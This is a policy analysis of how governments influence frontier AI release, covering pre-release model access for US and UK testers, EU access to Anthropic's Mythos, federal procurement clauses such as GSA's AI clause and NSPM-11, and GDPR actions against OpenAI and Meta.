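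On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). According to Kelly, the request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the companies had launched on September 22.

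The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". UK AISI had tested earlier models, so the official's claim can be true only if American agencies always tested those models first.

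Anthropic appeared to comply, although reports do not establish whether the request came before or after its decision on Mythos 5.1. The company declined to comment to Politico. It is unclear what OpenAI did, and the company declined to comment to Bloomberg.

The security argument has some force, because each additional organisation that holds an unreleased model is another place it could be stolen from. But if UK AISI, which has more staff and money than CAISI, has to wait for American testers, it may have too little time to find a flaw before release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

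The administration then reportedly changed its mind. The Daily Telegraph reported on October 11 that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to a Reuters account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the report lacked official American confirmation.

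Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The restored access covers unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. At the time, Narayan was preparing a speech arguing that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, nearly the opposite of Trump's position. Britain therefore doesn't seem to have regained its access by agreeing with Washington about regulation. But UK AISI's access still depends on the goodwill of both the developers and the White House.

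### The European Commission and Mythos

The European Commission began pressing for access to Mythos soon after Anthropic announced the model in April. That spring, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the EU's powers to enforce the AI Act took effect in August, the Commission would ensure that it got access if it needed to, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. OpenAI was quicker to offer the Commission a model, and EU officials had GPT-5.5-Cyber by the summer.

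Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate. heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that one difficult question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used its model. An agency that scans its networks with an outside company's model may expose its weaknesses to that company.

Under the agreement of June 1, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency to get the model. But the agreement was only in principle, and Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* explained that the two sides still had to settle the terms and a secure way to use the model.

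Less than two weeks later, the American export controls took Mythos offline. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, concluded that the EU was waiting for access and that Washington could block it overnight. It wanted the Commission's AI Office to be able to test models' hacking abilities itself. That would reduce Europe's dependence on developers' test results, but the office would still need access to any model whose weights were not public.

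The administration lifted the controls on June 30. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Commission still hoped to intensify its talks with Anthropic at that point, and that the Commerce Department could withdraw access again. On September 10, a Commission spokesperson said that Anthropic had given ENISA access to Mythos 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. The announcement came more than three months after the agreement in principle and nine days after American organisations got Mythos 5.1. The EU's new enforcement powers, then about five weeks old, may have helped, but the spokesperson credited only discussions with the company.

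Other governments also want more predictable treatment. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help shape controls on such technology instead of having them imposed. The Canadian developer Cohere, which could gain customers from American restrictions, expects governments to work with American companies where possible and build alternatives otherwise. An access policy that seems arbitrary could therefore cost American developers sales long after a restriction ends.

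### Staged release as a security measure

Glasswing is good evidence that a head start helps defenders. By June, its first partners, about 50 organisations, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A good reason to admit software makers first is that when they repair a widely used program, millions of customers are safer, even though those customers never had access to the model.

But defenders benefit only after someone fixes the flaws. Anthropic reported that verifying, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck, so a longer head start would help only if maintainers could work through the backlog. The 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 was very short for fixing flaws, but more useful for testing OpenAI's safeguards, including whether they blocked legitimate work.

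A head start also loses its value once attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without adequate safeguards. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need advanced defensive tools. If 20 or even 200 organisations get early access, most of those who need the tools still have to rely on fixes made by others.

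Developers can also stage access by capability instead of by date. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has additional safeguards against dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. The public can use Fable for ordinary work while vetted organisations use Mythos. This greatly reduces the vetted group's commercial advantage, if the public version's safeguards hold. Anthropic extended the approach on October 6 by dividing access to its cybersecurity tools into three tiers and moving Glasswing's members into one of them.

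### Favouritism and published criteria

The risk of favouritism grows when the government chooses who gets early access. A company that Anthropic turns down can try OpenAI, but if the same officials approve both developers' lists, they can exclude it from both. A developer may also hesitate to complain on a customer's behalf, because it will need the officials' cooperation for its next release.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how a president could abuse this power. The administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. It could also hold back one developer's model while allowing the release of a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical and come from a think tank opposed to the administration.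 There is no public evidence that officials chose GPT-5.6's first users for political reasons, though the secrecy about the names would make such evidence hard to find.

Less dramatic favouritism seems more likely. Even without a corrupt motive, officials under time pressure may choose large contractors they already know over a small company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals. The small company might never learn that they had considered it.

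Published criteria would make both kinds of favouritism easier to detect. Anthropic's standard for Glasswing is a reasonable starting point, since it is based on how many people an attack on an organisation's code could harm and whether the organisation can keep the model secure. The government could add a deadline for its decisions and a requirement to explain refusals. A rejected hospital supplier could then compare its case with the standard, and Congress could check whether officials had applied it consistently. Allied governments would also know what security arrangements they needed before asking for access.

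Thieves could use a list of organisations with an unreleased hacking model to choose targets, so the government might publish the names only after general release. Officials would also have to use judgement in applying any criteria, and could use a broad national security exception to get around them. The Center for American Progress therefore wants Congress to require disclosure of restrictions and let courts review them. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies could eventually run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body might be less open to political pressure, but it would need published criteria too, especially if its members were also competing for access.

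The administration may already have written some rules. In early July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the standards under negotiation would clarify who gets access at home and abroad. If the August framework contains those standards, most organisations that might apply for access cannot read them.

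## How government contracts become rules for AI developers

The June 2026 order disclaims any licensing requirement, but it does not limit the conditions that agencies can put in their contracts. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argues that those conditions could make voluntary testing compulsory for any company that wants federal business. She points out that the government is the largest buyer, writes the purchasing rules and decides who may compete, a combination of powers that no ordinary customer has over its suppliers.

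This helps explain why developers welcomed an order that couldn't compel them. Within days of the signing, OpenAI said it would give the government early access to its covered models, and Sam Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right". The companies also expected to help write the framework, but they were already selling to the government, wanted to sell more, and had just watched the Pentagon try to blacklist Anthropic over a contract dispute.

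Tillipman describes three ways a purchaser's preference can become a mandate: Congress can pass a statute, the executive branch can change its purchasing policy, or an individual agency can write the preference into its own contracts. Outsiders will notice a statute but may never hear about a term in one agency's contract.

### From preference to requirement

Tillipman's model for a statute is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy computers, software and other technology that people with disabilities can use. The law doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else. But companies that wanted federal business had to document how accessible their products were, usually on a form called the "Voluntary Product Accessibility Template", and other public bodies and large companies began asking for the same document. Companies found it cheaper to build accessibility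 into one product than to maintain a separate federal version, so Section 508 also changed products that the government never bought. It helped that the standard was public, unlike the benchmark under the June order, which is classified.

Purchasing policy usually starts with a presidential order. The Office of Management and Budget then tells agencies what to require, and officials amend the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing. To apply a new term before amending the regulation, they can issue a "deviation", which changes the rules for a whole class of contracts.

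The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began in 2011 as budget-office guidance on how agencies should check the security of cloud services. Agencies came to rely on a shared assessment, and a company without one soon had little chance of selling them cloud services. Congress did not write the programme into law until 2022. Purchasing staff face the same problem with frontier models. Most cannot judge a model's hacking ability, and none wants to be the one who chose a model that later causes a major attack, so they have good reason to rely on a central test even when no rule requires it.

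Defence contractors delayed and weakened one such rule but did not prevent it. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which grew out of a 2010 executive order, requires them to show that they protect sensitive government information. The Pentagon introduced the certification in 2020 with five levels. After contractors objected to the cost, the Pentagon cut the levels to three in 2021 and let many companies assess themselves. The final contracting rule took effect only in November 2025. Tillipman observes that contractors fight over the terms but rarely stop selling to the government.

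FedRAMP and CMMC took more than ten years to go from the first order or guidance to a binding rule. A frontier model would be long out of date by then. Purchasing rules for AI have moved faster. Trump signed an order on political bias in AI in July 2025, and within a year agencies were putting the resulting terms into contracts.

### Floors and discriminators

An agency can favour developers that take part in government testing by writing that preference into its solicitation, the document that invites bids and explains how the agency will judge them. This does not require a new statute or order. The preference can be a floor, which a bidder must meet to win the contract, or a discriminator, which only improves a bidder's score.

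Suppose an agency wants to buy a chatbot and scores each bid out of 100, with 90 points for quality and price and 10 for taking part in government testing. Company A has refused testing and scores 82. Company B scores 75 on quality and price, but it has taken part in testing, so its total is 85 and it wins the contract. Testing is a discriminator here, because company A was free to refuse and could still have won by beating company B by more than 10 points on quality and price. If testing were a floor, the agency would reject company A without comparing the two chatbots.

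Company A will probably agree to testing before the next tender. Once every serious bidder has agreed, they all get the 10 points and the criterion no longer separates them. The agency can then make testing a minimum requirement, or floor, without losing any of them. Tillipman thinks a discriminator is often more powerful than a floor at first, because it changes what companies do before anyone announces a mandate.

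Real federal tenders often use ratings such as "acceptable" and "outstanding" instead of points, which makes the advantage harder for outsiders to measure. An agency can also consider testing when it decides whether a company is responsible enough to hold a contract. A losing bidder can challenge the published criteria and how the agency applied them, but Tillipman thinks a challenge might not extend to a classified benchmark. Her argument is partly a forecast, because she describes how agencies could reward participation in frontier testing but gives no example of a tender that already does.

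### What the AI purchasing rules cover

Agencies have so far used AI contracts mainly to control political bias, the handling of government data and the reliability of military systems. The main measures had the following status in December 2026.

| Measure | Where it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Budget-office memo M-26-04 | Language models that agencies buy, except for national security systems | In force; lapses on December 11, 2027 unless the budget director extends it |
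| Energy Department clause | The department's applicable contracts and all tiers of subcontractors | In use by June 2026 |
| General Services Administration (GSA) clause | GSA contracts for language models that handle government data | In force since October 19, 2026; formal rulemaking still to come |
| National security memorandum NSPM-11 | Military, intelligence and other national security agencies | In force since June 5, 2026 |
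| CAISI's agreement with GSA | Models on USAi, a shared platform for federal agencies | Signed in March 2026 |

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out how agencies should carry out Trump's order on bias, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The memo, M-26-04, is by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, and has two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

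Every new solicitation for a language model must include terms on these principles. The vendor has to supply its acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides, and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes the developer made to comply with another government's regulations. A developer that adjusted a model for the EU's AI Act might have to explain the changes to an American agency. Vought told agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

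M-26-04 allows agencies to make the disclosures a minimum requirement for vendors. Under the memo, agencies should make the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. A footnote also lets them use the disclosures to compare bids if the solicitation includes a relevant criterion.

The word "material" also matters under the False Claims Act, which can make a company pay triple damages for knowingly getting public money through a false statement. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that calling a requirement material helps the government's case but doesn't settle it. If officials keep paying even though they know about a violation, a court is much less likely to find that the requirement was material. An administration that kept paying for a model it knew was biased could therefore find it hard to recover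 its money.

This is a real possibility, according to Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*. Merve Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, was part of a coalition that warned the budget office about conspiratorial and inflammatory answers from xAI's model Grok. The coalition argued that buying Grok violated Trump's order, but the administration kept expanding its use. Hickok also criticises M-26-04 for relying on vendors' tests of their own models, although an earlier budget-office memo on AI purchasing required independent evaluation. Most leading developers already had contracts when M-26-04 came out, and agencies have to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Agencies should add the terms before they extend a contract, but they can leave it largely unchanged until then.

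The Energy Department turned the principles into a standard contract clause. Tillipman reports that the department treats compliance as material and warns that violations may lead to termination. The clause also has a mandatory flow-down, which requires suppliers to pass it on to subcontractors at every tier. If an engineering company sells the department software that contains a frontier model, the model's developer may have to accept the clause without dealing with the department.

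Requirements can reach the developer even without a mandatory flow-down term. The prime contractor, the company that signs with the government, has to certify that its product meets the requirements. If the developer's actions make that certification false, the prime contractor may face a False Claims Act case. It can protect itself by asking the developer for matching promises on matters such as audits, incident reports and the use of data.

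### The GSA clause

GSA has the widest reach of any civilian buyer because many agencies order from its schedules, which are standing contracts with approved suppliers. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) explains that GSA can add a clause to all of these contracts at once through a "mass modification", and that it often refuses requests for exceptions.

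In March 2026, GSA planned to set rules for AI developers through a strict AI clause in its contracts, but industry criticism delayed and narrowed it (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). A second draft in June drew more than 75 comments. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections, and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

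GSA announced the final clause on September 28. It issued the clause as a deviation, so the clause works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts, could use the clause immediately and could also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to put it into its schedules on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

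The rules on data could directly affect how developers build their next models. Many AI companies use what customers type to improve their models, and federal employees produce a lot of expert text. The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would give the government ownership of everything officials put into a model and everything they get out of it. Companies would not be allowed to use this data to train or improve models for other customers, or to guide their own marketing and business strategy. The government would also own any custom versions a company made for it, but the company would keep the underlying model.

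According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the June draft kept these bans and added bans on selling the data or giving it to unauthorised companies. The draft also confirmed that contractors would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

The final clause defines another category, "government usage context", for records that together reveal how the government works, even if no single record is sensitive. For example, a log might show that one office had suddenly asked hundreds of questions about a foreign port. Tillipman had suggested a similar test at a public meeting in July.

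The clause also lets the government test a model after buying it. Agencies may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else they choose. In both drafts, GSA reserved the right to hide its benchmarks from the vendor. A vendor must report within seven days any material change that substantially weakens a model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. The government can "suspend use of the LLM at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the company had fixed the problem.

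Buyers also get some time to test a new model before they lose the old one. The March draft asked vendors to make reasonable efforts to provide 30 days of access to a major new version before withdrawing the old one, and 15 days for a minor version. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in the final clause and recommends that private buyers copy it. One blog post is weak evidence of a trend, but the accessibility standard spread through this kind of copying. The arrangement protects the agency but is not a pre-release review, because the public may already be using the new version while the agency tests it.

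The final clause is milder on foreign control than the March draft, which would have banned any AI component that a foreign company had made or controlled. Prime contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control terms down for fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as their weights. The exemption does not cover models that are only open-weight, so a contractor that built a product on a Chinese one such as GLM-5.2 would probably struggle to satisfy the terms. The European Commission is also considering origin rules. Covington, another law firm, describes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act that would set "sovereignty" requirements for cloud companies selling to public bodies.

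GSA removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles". Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from Tillipman's reaction to the change. But agencies can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the shorter text as a political weapon, but had less room to do so.

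### Terms that remove safeguards

Developers often forbid uses of their models that the law allows. For example, a developer's policy might bar an agency from building profiles of Americans from data it had bought, even where doing so would be lawful. GSA's March draft would have settled such a disagreement in the agency's favour. It required a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and included a rule that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the company's discretionary policies.

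GSA's draft would not have required anyone to retrain a model, so refusals learned in training could have stayed. But Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) warned that the draft would have restricted filters and other guardrails outside the model. A developer might have had to switch off even an effective filter if the law did not require it.

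The June draft dropped the broad licence. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists this among the main protections contractors gained. Letson and colleagues report that the new licence covered only the work described in each contract or order.

Lawyers disagreed about whether GSA had also removed the ban on refusals. Letson and colleagues thought the ban was largely unchanged, and so did Ramsden and Loring in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation* (2026). But Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reported that GSA had removed it. It is unclear whether any version of the ban survived into the final clause. The clause overrides a company's conflicting terms of service, so a developer can't rely on its standard policy to preserve a restriction that the contract removes.

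Privacy protections can also weaken safeguards. Both GSA drafts required "eyes off" handling, meaning a company's staff could see government data only in exceptional cases or not at all. Developers catch some misuse by reviewing suspicious conversations, so the requirement would make it harder for them to notice an official, or someone with a stolen government account, trying to get help with a cyberattack.

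The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days after the June order, goes further for military and intelligence systems. It directs agencies to make sure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or degrade a system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The military has a good argument for this, because a supplier that switched off a system during an operation could get people killed. The government can also reasonably argue that elected leaders and the chain of command should decide how to use a weapon, within the law. But if a developer needed to fix a military system as quickly as OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent, it would have to wait for officials to approve any fix that materially changed the system. The developer also couldn't withdraw the model if it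 discovered officials were using it for something the company considered dangerous.

NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This applies even if the company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. One refusal should not be enough to end a contract, but the memorandum doesn't define how many would be.

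The memorandum also set deadlines for rules that might matter more than its general principles. The secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security systems. Agencies had the same period to change their purchasing so they could get the most advanced models quickly from several suppliers. Faster purchasing would give developers another reason to bring new models to the government early, but it would also put testers under pressure to finish quickly. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicted that the memorandum's policies would become contract requirements.

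Civil-liberties groups wanted firmer limits on the government's own conduct. The memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor speech, but *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), dismissed such assurances as lip service. EPIC has a point about enforcement, because the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer's own restrictions might have been one of the few outside checks on using AI for unlawful surveillance or censorship.

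### CAISI's role in purchasing

CAISI became an adviser to federal buyers in March 2026, when it signed an agreement to support evaluations for USAi. GSA runs this platform so that agencies can try models from several developers and adopt the ones they like. Hickok quotes an earlier government statement that USAi did not "have guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers". CAISI could therefore provide some of the independent testing that M-26-04 leaves out, if it has the money and staff.

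Under the agreement, CAISI also helps a platform where AI developers want to find customers, while asking those same developers for voluntary access to unreleased models. A developer could reasonably wonder whether refusing access would hurt its sales, even if CAISI's staff kept the two jobs entirely separate.

A developer that does take part can mention it in a bid. Tillipman stresses that the "covered" label under the June order is a warning about a model's abilities, not a seal of approval. But a purchasing official without technical training may still be reassured that the government has examined a model, and may prefer that model to one the government hasn't seen.

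Tillipman would rather have CAISI run the public part of the system. CAISI would publish a common testing method and accredit outside assessors to apply it, while the National Security Agency kept its knowledge of particular threats in a classified annex. Companies would know what standard they had to meet, and Congress and the courts could check how agencies used the results. Dividing the tests among several assessors would also avoid putting every unreleased model in one office. Only Congress could give CAISI the money and legal basis for this.

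### How much pressure contracts can apply

The known federal contracts are very small compared with the developers' other income. Hickok reports that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok to the government for 18 months at 42 cents per agency. OpenAI's equivalent contract, due to run until August 2026, cost $1. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI larger contracts, worth up to $200 million each.

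In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at about $100 billion by July 2026. If each company had earned the full $200 million from the Pentagon in a single year, the total would have been 0.4% of that revenue. Classified contracts could raise the share, but both companies could clearly survive without selling directly to the government.

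Developers probably want something besides revenue from these sales, because the prices are very low. An agency that has trained its staff on one company's model may keep using it when the price goes up, and other large customers may trust a product that the government uses. A developer might accept an unwelcome contract term to protect these benefits, but probably not one that damaged its much larger private business.

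Flow-down makes government spending more important than these figures suggest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to federal agencies and offer frontier models to their customers, and many defence and software contractors build those models into their products. These companies may have far more federal revenue at stake than the developers do. If an agency demanded a testing record for every model in a contractor's product, the contractor would have to press the developer for one or switch to a competitor's model. NSPM-11 creates a similar risk for contractors that depend on a developer the government has decided to avoid.

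However, a contractor may not be able to put much pressure on a developer, especially if the contractor is a small software company using a model from OpenAI. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of federal suppliers, told GSA in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors do not own the model they use and cannot compel its developer to do anything. M-26-04 acknowledges that what an agency can learn through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

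GSA also narrowed its clause between June and September. The June draft covered developers, operators, integrators and service providers according to their role. Nvidia objected that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final version applies only to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer whose model runs entirely on a contractor's servers might never handle that data, so the clause might not cover it. The clause also exempts AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. An accounting company could serve an agency while its staff used an untested model for internal work.

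The effect on the public also depends on what a contract requires. Developers can keep government data separate, change a filter or write different instructions for federal users without altering the commercial product, and some already sell government versions. Section 508 changed ordinary products because separate versions cost more, but developers can meet many AI contract terms with a cheap separate version. A requirement to test the underlying model before release would affect the public more directly, because the government and commercial versions usually share the same weights. If agencies started to award points for that testing in their tenders, a developer that wanted the points would have to submit the model it was about to release to the public.

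## How privacy law reaches model training and release

A developer can avoid a contract term by giving up the contract, but privacy law covers almost any company that handles information about people, including companies that sell nothing to the government. Frontier developers handle a great deal of this information. They train models on text copied from the web, much of it about identifiable people, and a finished model sometimes repeats what it has memorised. Users also type in more personal information, including details of their health, jobs and families.

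Without requiring a licence, a privacy regulator can ask where a developer got its training data, demand a risk assessment, or order the company to stop processing certain data. A company that may not process Italians' data can't run a chatbot in Italy, so an order about data can have the same effect as an order blocking the chatbot's release.

### The European procedure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) began to apply in 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU, and national authorities enforce it. Britain kept a very similar law after leaving the EU.

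The GDPR requires a developer to have one of six justifications, called lawful bases, before it processes personal data. Consent is one of them, but no developer could ask everyone who appears on the web, so developers mostly rely on "legitimate interest". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, sets out the test for this basis in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The developer must identify a lawful and specific interest, such as building a chatbot. It must need the personal data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way of achieving it. The rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest.

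The last part of the test depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. Someone who described an illness on a public forum in 2009 probably didn't expect the post to be used to train a language model. A developer can strengthen its case by skipping websites whose operators object to scraping, replacing real names with invented ones, or giving people time to object between collecting the data and using it.

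If the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, the company must also carry out an impact assessment before it starts. The company writes the assessment itself, but a regulator can object to it. In October 2023 Britain's Information Commissioner threatened to stop Snap from offering My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, because he thought Snap had assessed the risks to children poorly. Snap rewrote the assessment, and the commissioner closed the case in May 2024. A missing assessment can also delay a launch. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU release of its chatbot Bard after the Irish authority said it had not seen one. Bard reached the EU a month later.

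A company must consult the authority before going ahead if a high risk remains after it has applied its safeguards, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Prior Consultation*. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice and can add six more for a complex case. VeraSafe's *Article 36 EU GDPR Prior consultation* reproduces the rule, which also lets the authority use its enforcement powers at this stage.

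Fourteen weeks is more than three times the 30 days of government access under the June 2026 order. This process is the closest the GDPR comes to an approval system, but a developer that considers its own safeguards adequate does not have to go through it.

An authority that finds a violation can restrict or ban the processing, order the company to erase data, and impose a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Under the "one-stop-shop" rule, a company's lead regulator is the authority in the country where it has its main EU office. Google, Meta, X and OpenAI have their main EU offices in Ireland, which gives the Irish Data Protection Commission unusual influence over American developers.

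### Italy's 2023 suspension of ChatGPT

In early 2023 OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU, so each national data protection authority could act against it in its own country. On March 20 a fault in ChatGPT caused a data breach. Ten days later Italy's authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed the service to Italian users.

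The Garante objected to more than the breach. Paganini (2023), in *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy’s demands*, reports that the Garante saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on such a scale to train the model. It also complained that OpenAI did not tell people about the collection and exposed children to unsuitable answers. The Garante's own tests showed that ChatGPT's information about people was not always accurate.

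On April 11 the Garante told OpenAI what it had to do to get the ban lifted. Garante Privacy's press release *ChatGPT* (2023) set April 30 as the deadline for most of the measures. OpenAI reopened the service on April 28.

| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| A clear notice about how ChatGPT uses personal data | Published a notice for users and non-users, and put its privacy policy on the sign-up page |
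| A legal basis other than contract for training on users' data | Chose legitimate interest |
| A way to correct false statements about a person, or erase them if correction was impossible | Offered erasure, and said that correction was technically impossible |
| A way for users and non-users to object to training | Gave everyone in Europe an opt-out form |
| An age gate immediately, and a system to verify ages by September 30 | Asked for a date of birth, blocked children under 13, and asked older minors to confirm parental consent |
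| A public information campaign by May 15 | Did not carry it out, according to the Garante's later decision |

A ban of about four weeks changed how OpenAI dealt with people across Europe. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the company had also made some of the new information available outside Europe.

But these were changes to the notices, forms and sign-up pages around the model. The Garante did not demand that OpenAI retrain the model or remove what the model had already learned, and an Italian who opted out on April 28 could affect only later training. OpenAI's statement that it couldn't correct errors helps explain why the Garante accepted erasure as an alternative to correction.

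### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. On November 2, 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to the regulator and had not shown that it identified a legal basis before it began training. It also objected to the privacy policy, the lack of age verification and OpenAI's failure to run an information campaign ordered earlier.

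OpenAI went to court, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company guarantee the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

The reason was jurisdiction. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base on February 15, 2024, almost nine months before the fine. The Garante had sent Ireland only the violations it considered ongoing, and argued that it could still punish those that had ended by that February date. The judge rejected this distinction and held, relying on earlier EDPB guidance, that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the old one has already made its final decision. Otherwise, a court would have to examine the violations in detail to determine which authority should have handled them.

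The academic commentary *Establish, Then Escape* argues that the Rome court's ruling may leave nobody able to punish OpenAI's conduct around the launch of ChatGPT. Ireland's jurisdiction comes from OpenAI's office there, which didn't exist as an EU base at the time. The commentary gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU base. If DeepSeek got one recognised a month before the first fine, then under the court's reasoning every pending case would fall.

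A gap is a real danger, but the Rome court assumed that the Irish authority could take over the case. It did not hold that Ireland lacked the power to act, and it noted that other national authorities had already sent their files there. Whether there is a gap depends on what Ireland does with those files and on whether the EU's Court of Justice agrees with the Rome court.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that the Italian fine had been the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI. Days before the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court had annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon because the regulator had not properly considered fault and proportionality, although the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law.

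The temporary ban was much more effective than the fine, because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back immediately but could contest a fine for years. An authority outside Ireland could probably still impose such a ban on OpenAI, because the GDPR lets any authority take provisional measures for up to three months in an emergency. Developers without an EU base are more exposed to bans. DeepSeek did not engage with the GDPR's requirements, and Italy's ban on it was still in force in March 2026.

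### Ireland's dealings with Meta and X

The Irish Data Protection Commission has affected training data more than Italy did, without issuing a fine. In 2024 Meta planned to train its language models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. After talks with the commission, Meta agreed in June to pause the plan throughout the European Economic Area.

The pause lasted almost a year. During that time the commission asked the EDPB for a formal opinion, and Meta revised its plan. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta improved its notices and objection process, removed identifying details from data, and filtered the model's outputs. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to block the revised plan, but the court refused in May 2025, and Meta started training that month.

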